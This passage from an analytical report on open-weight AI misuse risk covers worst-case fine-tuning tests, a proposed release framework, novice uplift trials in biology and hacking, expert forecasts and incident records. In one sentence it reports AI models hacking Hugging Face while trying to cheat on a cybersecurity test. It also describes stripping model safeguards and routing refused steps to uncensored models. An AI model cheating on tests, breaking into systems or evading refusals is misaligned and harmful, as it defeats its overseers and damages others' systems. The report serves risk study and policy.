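OpenAI assumed the attacker was a team with a million dollars and Meta assumed an amateur, so their conclusions are not directly comparable. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

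Thinking Machines, an American company, came closer to OpenAI's approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. The company retrained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the copies gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and hacking.

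But Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for the copies trained not to refuse, so readers cannot check its conclusion. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The test also appears to have been milder than OpenAI's, since Thinking Machines describes training the copies to comply but not to become better at biology or hacking.

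Chinese developers have relied more on changing the model or the timing of its release. Constantin reported that Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it more widely as a service, and published the weights last. DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review in the journal *Nature*. Tse and colleagues cite the resulting paper's warnings that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

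Cost may discourage some developers from doing a full worst-case test. A company has to pay for the retraining and find specialists who can judge the results. Casper and colleagues say there is limited research on safety tools made for open-weight models, so a small developer might also have to build much of the test itself.

### A proposed standard

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the earlier framework's safeguards relied on the developer keeping control of the model after release.

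Tse and colleagues propose a new framework that would require developers to test a frontier model under worst-case harmful fine-tuning before publishing its weights. Developers would judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Testers would need full access to the weights, and developers would test again after any major change in the model's training, tools or method of release. Tse and colleagues also want stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

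The results would place each model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips or retrains the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or limiting it to approved users.
- Red: the model has crossed a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

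The yellow zone gives developers an option between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach, and Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. But these precautions last only until the developer releases the weights. Staged release gave defenders some time with GLM-5.3 before the weights came out, but the model was still useful for attacking Firefox a few weeks later.

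The framework addresses the moving baseline by warning that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable, and by asking developers to review periodically whether the total should change their threshold. The red lines also provide an absolute limit. However, developers would set thresholds by a "holistic judgment" of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Two companies could use the framework in good faith and put the same model in different zones, and outsiders would have the same difficulty checking their decisions that METR had with OpenAI's.

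Another part of the framework could let the baseline move again, because it ties the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. Models well below them need only lighter measures. As closed models improve, a model that would have needed the most intensive tests one year could qualify for the lighter measures the next, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

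## Trials with human participants and forecasts by experts

A developer's test shows what a model can do, but an attack also requires a person who can use the model's help. If even a model without safeguards can't make an unskilled person capable of an attack, then few people are in A, the group who can act only with AI help, and weak safeguards matter much less. Researchers have tried to test this by giving volunteers a difficult task and an AI model to help.

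### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit novices and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able or motivated people end up mostly in one group. The internet-only group is needed for comparison because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have done just as well with the internet alone.

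Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Researchers learn more about real attacks when the task is closer to building a weapon, but the volunteers also learn more of the dangerous skills.

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published early studies in which people wrote plans or answered questions about biological threats. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI, but the models they tested are long obsolete. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that hands-on laboratory studies remained rare and were mostly short or limited to about ten people.

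### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues describe the largest public trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

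Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and had to work out how to reach each goal. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives some idea of what a novice could do after getting past the filters on a closed model.

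AI made no visible difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

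So few people completed the core tasks that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

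Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That seems fair, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

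The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help. Five participants completed the core tasks without AI, which shows that some novices can get quite far by themselves, at least when someone else supplies the laboratory and materials.

### What held the novices back

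People who doubt that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons often point to tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned through practice. Without it, a novice might fail even with correct laboratory instructions.

The DNA task seemed at first to confirm this. The researchers recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for it as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the right product. It looked as though the models had told people what to do and the people had then failed to do it in the lab.

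Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on a review of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

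Someone could choose the materials and method entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse with badly worded questions. If wrong advice was a large part of the barrier, the barrier is already shrinking.

How much it has shrunk is unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the newer models' advice but did not have new volunteers use those models. The 41% may also overstate how easy the bench work is, because people who chose the right materials may have been more careful at everything else. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still said that future trials could find greater uplift.

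#### Which laboratory skills are hard to learn

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills and that a lack of laboratory experience therefore gives little protection.

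They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that even secondary-school students become competent at laboratory work. But most of these people had teachers, equipment and no reason to hide their work, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret.

Active Site's results support part of the argument. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, so the trial was too short to show whether the rest needed expert judgment or just more practice.

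Text may also be a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Uplift on paper and at the bench

AI seems far more useful to novices when they only have to write something. The UK AI Security Institute compared non-experts who used leading models with a group that had only the internet. It asked both groups to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

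That is a large effect, though smaller than it sounds. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes it as making a feasible plan almost five times more likely, but the 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

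Models themselves also do very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Active Site's participants had access to o3, but it did not noticeably help them finish.

Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because experts write the questions in most benchmarks, using the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants also used AI unevenly, and about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of their experiments. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

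Transformer also reports that the UK institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. This does not necessarily contradict Active Site's result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with AI and without it. Measuring uplift requires knowing how many succeeded in each group, and the institute did not release those numbers with its December 2025 report.

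### A trial with hackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial on hacking, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the participants AI and assigned everyone three simulated multi-stage attacks. Almost nobody could finish the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

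The novices seemed to gain the most. On the easiest attack, AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference could have been due to chance. AI helped mostly at the beginning, by giving people basic skills or the motivation to carry on. This fits the argument that lower barriers can draw in people who would otherwise have given up.

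Unlike Active Site, RAND left the models' refusals in place. Half of the AI users had a request refused, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. A model without refusals would have saved them the time spent on follow-ups, so the trial may understate what a novice could get from downloading such a model, if it was as capable as those RAND used.

The trial probably also understates current hacking uplift because its participants used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that by October 2026 an open-weight model could build working exploits, doing most of the technical work itself. A trial that mainly measures how well AI teaches people to hack will miss part of the danger if people no longer need to learn how.

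### From volunteers to attackers

An attacker may be much more determined than a paid volunteer. Active Site barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions and let them drop out at any time. An attacker could practise for a year and learn to use the models better.

But the volunteers also had big advantages. They had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and permission to be there. The organisers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to complete a whole project. A real attacker would need to find a laboratory, get the materials and complete every step without attracting attention. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more.

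Averages could also hide a large effect on a few people. If AI made one novice in a thousand able to cause serious harm and did nothing for the rest, a trial with 77 AI users would almost certainly miss it. In a large population, one in a thousand could still be many people, though only those with harmful intent would add to the number of capable malicious users.

We also can't infer much from these laboratory results about people who already have some training, because a biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to spot a bad answer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists.

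Trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. But an old trial of closed models can still be informative about newer open-weight ones. If open-weight models trail by a year or less in biology, as they seem to in general ability, by mid-2026 an open-weight model with its safeguards removed could offer roughly the help that Active Site tested. On this evidence, that help was modest. The closed models of 2026, which no longer make some of the old mistakes, are a better guide to what people may be able to download in 2027.

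### Forecasts of a catastrophe

The chance of a catastrophe depends on laboratory skill, but also on how many people would try to cause one, whether they could get materials, and how far a disease would spread. No experiment can measure all of this, so researchers have asked experts for their judgment.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives their estimates of the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer depended heavily on what the question assumed:

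| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years. At 1.5%, it would be one every 67 years.

The safeguards in the last row cut the risk by two thirds and almost cancelled the effect of AI. They required companies to keep the weights of frontier models closed and to protect the models against jailbreaks. In the major economies, companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material also had to screen their customers and orders.

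The condition about closed weights is easy to miss because the institute's list of key findings mentions only "anti-jailbreaking measures". The estimate of 0.4% depends on that condition, but developers have continued to publish the weights of models a few months behind the frontier. The estimate is therefore not a reason to feel reassured by better jailbreak defences on closed models alone.

The 0.4% also covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much protection comes from keeping models closed. DNA screening could stop an order whether the customer got help from Claude, a model stripped of its safeguards or a textbook, so some of the benefit would remain if weights were published. To separate the two effects, forecasters would need to estimate the risk with universal DNA screening and freely downloadable models.

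#### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Active Site's trial gave forecasters a rare chance to check their judgment. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that most had overestimated both the novices and the AI:

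| Median prediction or result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about laboratory work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and a single trial with nine successes is weak evidence for ranking forecasters.

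Learning the results changed respondents' views of catastrophic risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a reasonable response, since the trial was small and the models it tested were already becoming outdated.

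Parry and colleagues also asked people what they would conclude if the trial were repeated with newer models. In a scenario where 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a scenario where half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These answers nearly fit a straight line, as if 0.2 percentage points of the risk were unrelated to how well novices do in the laboratory and the other 0.1 grew in proportion to their success. Multiplying the 0.1 by five gives a total of 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%. So forecasters seem to think that novices' skill matters but that most of today's risk comes from other sources. These presumably include accidents, since Parry and colleagues count an accidental release from a laboratory as a human-caused outbreak.

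After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes, which is a reason to think these forecasts are too low. The same forecasters' earlier predictions were too high, and they may have overcorrected.

#### How much weight the percentages can bear

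The two surveys are hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert thought that the risk would rise to 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025. When the institute later surveyed the 77 people about Active Site's trial, their median estimate of the risk was only 0.3%, even though this survey used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing a trillion dollars in damage.

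The groups were different, and some people may not have known about o3's result. Others may have stopped regarding the test as a sign of danger once a model passed it. Whatever the reason, the fact that AI has met the condition attached to the 1.5% figure does not justify treating that figure as the current risk.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median was 0.18%, and later 0.10%. This is weak evidence for a lower figure, because predicting how students will do in a laboratory is quite different from predicting a terrorist attack or an epidemic.

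We won't soon learn from experience which estimate is right, either. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and by then the technology would have changed a great deal.

### Predicting the first major attack

Forecasts about smaller disasters may be easier to check. On October 15, 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. This one sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that future events could prove wrong.

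Casper explained the thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is similar to those in some AI laws and far below the 100,000 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey. Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

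This is plausible, since attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough. But it is also a very safe prediction, because it rules out only closed models with good safeguards. If a closed model did help with an attack, people would be tempted to say it must have been poorly safeguarded. To test the prediction, someone would have to define "poorly safeguarded" in advance, and could start from FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak.

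Investigators would also need to find out which model the attacker had used, which would be difficult if it ran on the attacker's own computer and no provider had logs. Attacks that used open-weight models could therefore be harder to recognise as AI-enabled.

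## Records of actual misuse

Attackers have used AI in hundreds of known cyberattacks and dozens of terrorist plots. These cases are better evidence of what malicious people do than a trial with paid volunteers, but the record underrepresents misuse of downloaded models. A company that runs a closed model can catch customers misusing it, but nobody monitors a model running on someone's own computer.

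### Recorded cyberattacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a dataset of published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or credibly appear to have. By November 17, 2026, it contained 289 incidents.

The compilers grade the evidence for each of the 289 cases. They class 146 as confirmed, meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said the attackers used AI and had evidence for it. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the attackers' code. The evidence for the other 33 is thin, and is sometimes only the attacker's own claim. Only 57 of the cases have reports from two or more independent publishers, so a mistake in the original report could easily go uncorrected.

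| Year | Incidents | Incidents in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The total for 2026 was more than double that for 2025 with six weeks of the year left. Some of the increase is probably due to greater attention, since security firms now look for signs of AI and reporters want to write about it. The compilers warn that their counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. But the share of incidents in which AI did attack work also rose, from 16% to 45%, which greater attention would not obviously cause.

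Many of the incidents have little to do with the safeguards on language models. All five incidents from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping call, which a chatbot's refusal to write malicious code would not prevent. The number of attacks that better refusals might have stopped is therefore well below 289.

The dataset is also a poor guide to whether attackers prefer open-weight or closed models. Only 119 of the incidents have a named model, so any split by type would leave out 59% of the record. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Of the 27 incidents from 2024, eight are listed under ChatGPT and none under an open-weight model. The compilers class all eight as confirmed. OpenAI can check its own logs for signs of misuse, which makes it much easier to confirm that someone used ChatGPT.

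Open-weight models do appear in later reports. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes Chinese hackers, some affiliated with the state, who more than doubled their attacks after adding DeepSeek to their operations. This is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote the summary and the hackers may have been expanding anyway. We also can't tell from the model's name which safeguards they avoided, because people can use DeepSeek through the company's own service or download it.

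### What hackers gain

Providers of closed models can see more of how people misuse them than outsiders can. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found growing use of AI for some of the most harmful stages of an attack, such as moving through a network after breaking in. It also found that carrying out every stage of an attack no longer required great technical sophistication. If so, some of the people it banned were in A, the group who can act only with AI help.

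A provider knows what its customers asked for but often doesn't know whether their attacks worked. Security researchers at Cisco Talos instead examined files that attackers had left behind. They found that refusals gave little protection, since most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

Talos also found that novices managed to create malicious tools, but the tools and their success were limited, while advanced users built far more impressive ones. This suggests that AI has so far helped people who were already dangerous more than it has helped beginners. In the formula for the actor pool, U would be getting more capable without A growing much.

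In RAND's trial with volunteers, by contrast, novices seemed to gain the most. Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things. RAND counted how many people completed a fairly easy simulated attack, and help with the basics is enough to raise that number. Talos looked at what people had built for themselves. But its evidence is biased, because it came only from attackers who left files for someone to find.

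#### Which models hackers choose

Check Point Research (2026) found that users of underground forums were still debating whether to use commercial models, dedicated jailbreak services or open models running on their own machines. More advanced attackers used commercial models for some work and switched to open or uncensored ones when a commercial provider restricted the output.

Switching between models weakens the protection that a closed model's refusals provide. An attacker who is refused at one step can do that step with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, then return to the closed model. The refusal matters only if the stripped model isn't good enough for that step, and this will be true of fewer steps as open-weight models improve.

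Beginners may not need to choose or set up a model. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. Restricted access and high costs had discouraged many criminals from adopting AI, but researchers told Axios that both barriers were starting to fall.

### Terrorist plots and questions about weapons

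Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, expects the count to rise because arrests and prosecutions often concern conduct from months or years earlier.

The 70 deaths do not measure uplift, because attributing a death to AI requires knowing whether the attacker would have failed without it, and that is rarely clear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making an explosive device from ChatGPT and YouTube. If the suspect could have learned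 enough from YouTube alone, ChatGPT made little difference.

Some of the help is ordinary. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, recounts a New York Times story in which members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and then used them in an attack. Pearl thinks a good book on motocross would probably have helped them just as much. It is hard to imagine a safeguard that would have stopped this, since many harmless motorcyclists ask the same questions.

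Pearl mainly discusses a Wall Street Journal investigation that bears more directly on the risk of mass harm. According to the Journal, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users, but the Journal reported that nobody notified the authorities. OpenAI said it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

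These hundreds of people can't be assumed to belong to the actor pool. Some may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the model, and few people who ask about a poison go on to use one. But the number also leaves out anyone who wasn't detected, including people who disguised the question well or asked a model that kept no records.

The episode also shows the limits of usage monitoring. If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI identified the users only after ChatGPT had answered at least some of them. A ban could stop them from getting more help from OpenAI, but not from another company's model or a model with its safeguards removed. Referring any dangerous users to the police could have done more than banning them.

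### The missing half of the record

When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can notice the misuse and report it. Investigators may still find the model on a seized computer or identify it from traces in an attacker's code, but only if the attack comes to light some other way. A would-be attacker who spends a month using a local model with its safeguards removed and then gives up goes uncounted, although OpenAI might have detected and reported the same attempt on ChatGPT.

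Differences in detection can badly distort a comparison of recorded misuse. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 use downloaded ones. Providers catch and report 20 of those using closed models, while investigators identify the model in only two of the attacks that used downloaded ones. The public record then contains 22 cases, and closed models account for 91% of them, even though attackers chose the two kinds equally often.

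The lack of records of downloaded models being misused is consistent with both widespread misuse and almost none. The frequency of ChatGPT in the existing records therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are safer, or that a huge amount of misuse goes unrecorded.

Attackers who use several models add to the distortion. If someone plans an operation with ChatGPT and uses a model stripped of its safeguards for the parts ChatGPT refuses, the part logged by ChatGPT may be the only part anyone learns about. The published case then looks like closed-model misuse, even though the stripped model may have given the most important help.

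Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company can create a record, but the record is useful only if the company keeps and checks it. None of the hosts that Epoch AI used for its Firefox test interrupted the work.

The sources outsiders rely on may also become less informative. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes them as limited: two simulated networks that the best models have nearly mastered, occasional reports from security firms, and AI companies' counts of the vulnerabilities their models find. Of these, only the security firms' reports can reveal much about how criminals use downloaded models. If skilled attackers switch to private copies as downloadable models improve, recorded cases could fall while misuse rises.

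### Stripped models on public sites

It is much easier to count the models whose refusals have been removed than to measure how much they are used. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", compared with about 600 in 2024. The true number of such models is higher, because people also remove refusals by other methods and use other labels.

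Even so, models labelled "abliterated" made up less than 2% of the 368,944 text-generation models that CSIS counted on Hugging Face in late May.

A tenfold increase in stripped models doesn't mean ten times as much misuse, because many of the listings are versions of the same few originals. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds made from gpt-oss alone. People also download these models to study them, to write violent fiction, or to avoid refusals of harmless questions. Download counts don't distinguish these people from someone planning an attack, or a person who tries a model once from one who uses it every day.

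Another reason the number of listings is a poor measure of danger is that an attacker needs only one stripped model that is good enough. The 600 available in 2024 were already more than anybody could use, so the next 5,400 probably did little by themselves to lower s, the share of people in A whom safeguards stop. The danger depends more on how capable the best stripped model is and how easily a beginner can run it. One stripped copy of a much stronger model could add more to the actor pool than thousands of new versions of weak ones.

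### Has harm increased?

A large rise in misuse might show up in population-wide figures even if individual cases are hard to find. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults whether they had experienced a cyber incident. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that the share who had did not detectably increase. The first poll coincided with the launch of Claude Fable 5, so the comparison covers a summer in which AI became much better at hacking.

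A poll can miss a moderate increase, though. Suppose each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% of them reported an incident in June. A rise to 12% would mean a fifth more victims, but it would fall within the margin of error. The poll also covers individuals, while skilled hackers often attack companies. And by September, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight hacking model of the time, had been available to download for only a few weeks. The result is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in attacks on the public over the summer, but it is weak evidence about the effect of that model.

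Figures for software vulnerabilities look far more alarming. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 major software suppliers and projects disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. A later update (Epoch AI, 2026) raised both the June figure and the earlier record, which reduced the ratio to just over three. July's total was about 2,500, roughly five times that record.

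The increase is less abrupt when smaller organisations are included. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) cover everyone who reports to the public register and give these totals for vulnerabilities rated high or critical:

| Month | Serious vulnerabilities disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,718 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 |
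| September 2026 | 7,749 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 |

On this wider count, June's total was only 1.4 times that of March, the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The sharper rise among major suppliers makes sense because several of them, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, had early access to the model as defenders.

A disclosed vulnerability usually means that someone found a flaw and reported it instead of exploiting it, so a surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are doing their job. Epoch AI adds that part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. But each disclosure also creates work for the people who have to install the fix, and an attacker can use the published fix to target anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The surge could therefore make software more dangerous for a few months but safer in the long run.

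AI can break into real systems, so a lack of ability can't explain the flat poll result. In late July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face by themselves while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. No malicious user was involved, so the incident isn't evidence of how many dangerous people there are, but it shows what such a person could do with a model that strong.

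### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

In early or mid-October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that warnings about their hacking ability had been exaggerated. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

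Lambert accepted that attacks would increase, but expected existing trends to speed up without a step change in risk. He also pointed out that events could disprove the prediction that current open-weight models would cause unprecedented harm. He was right to hold people to that prediction, because much of the debate about open weights has concerned unreleased models, and this model had been released and could be observed.

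But a month is a short time. Criminals need time to learn what a model can do, set it up and fit it into their work, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. An attack with GLM-5.3 might also never be traced to the model.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release only weakly supports Lambert's further claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent up to five months using Mythos to look for flaws. A leak in April would have given criminals the same ability before most of that work was done. If those preparations kept September quiet, the calm is evidence that the capability lag is worth having.

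In late October, a run of critical vulnerabilities, including some in the code-hosting service GitLab, led people to speak of a "Black October". Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. These events made Lambert less comfortable with his view, and on October 30 he published a partial revision. He largely stood by the view, but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a costly and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse.

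The revision was sensible, though October is not decisive evidence against his original argument. Disclosures had been climbing since spring, October's total was only about 10% above September's, and August had more critical vulnerabilities than October. The name "Black October" seems to reflect the importance of a few flaws, and the attention they got, more than a jump in their number. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked, so the Binance theft, though huge, is not a clear sign of a new era.

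The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Lambert expects more attacks and expensive repairs, roughly what the more careful warnings described. They still disagree about whether defenders can keep up as open-weight models improve. Repeating the Epoch AI and Ipsos poll after October would help answer this, as would counting successful attacks on companies. Neither would show which models the attackers had used, but a large enough rise in harm would matter whatever its source.

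### Whether terrorists would want a stripped model

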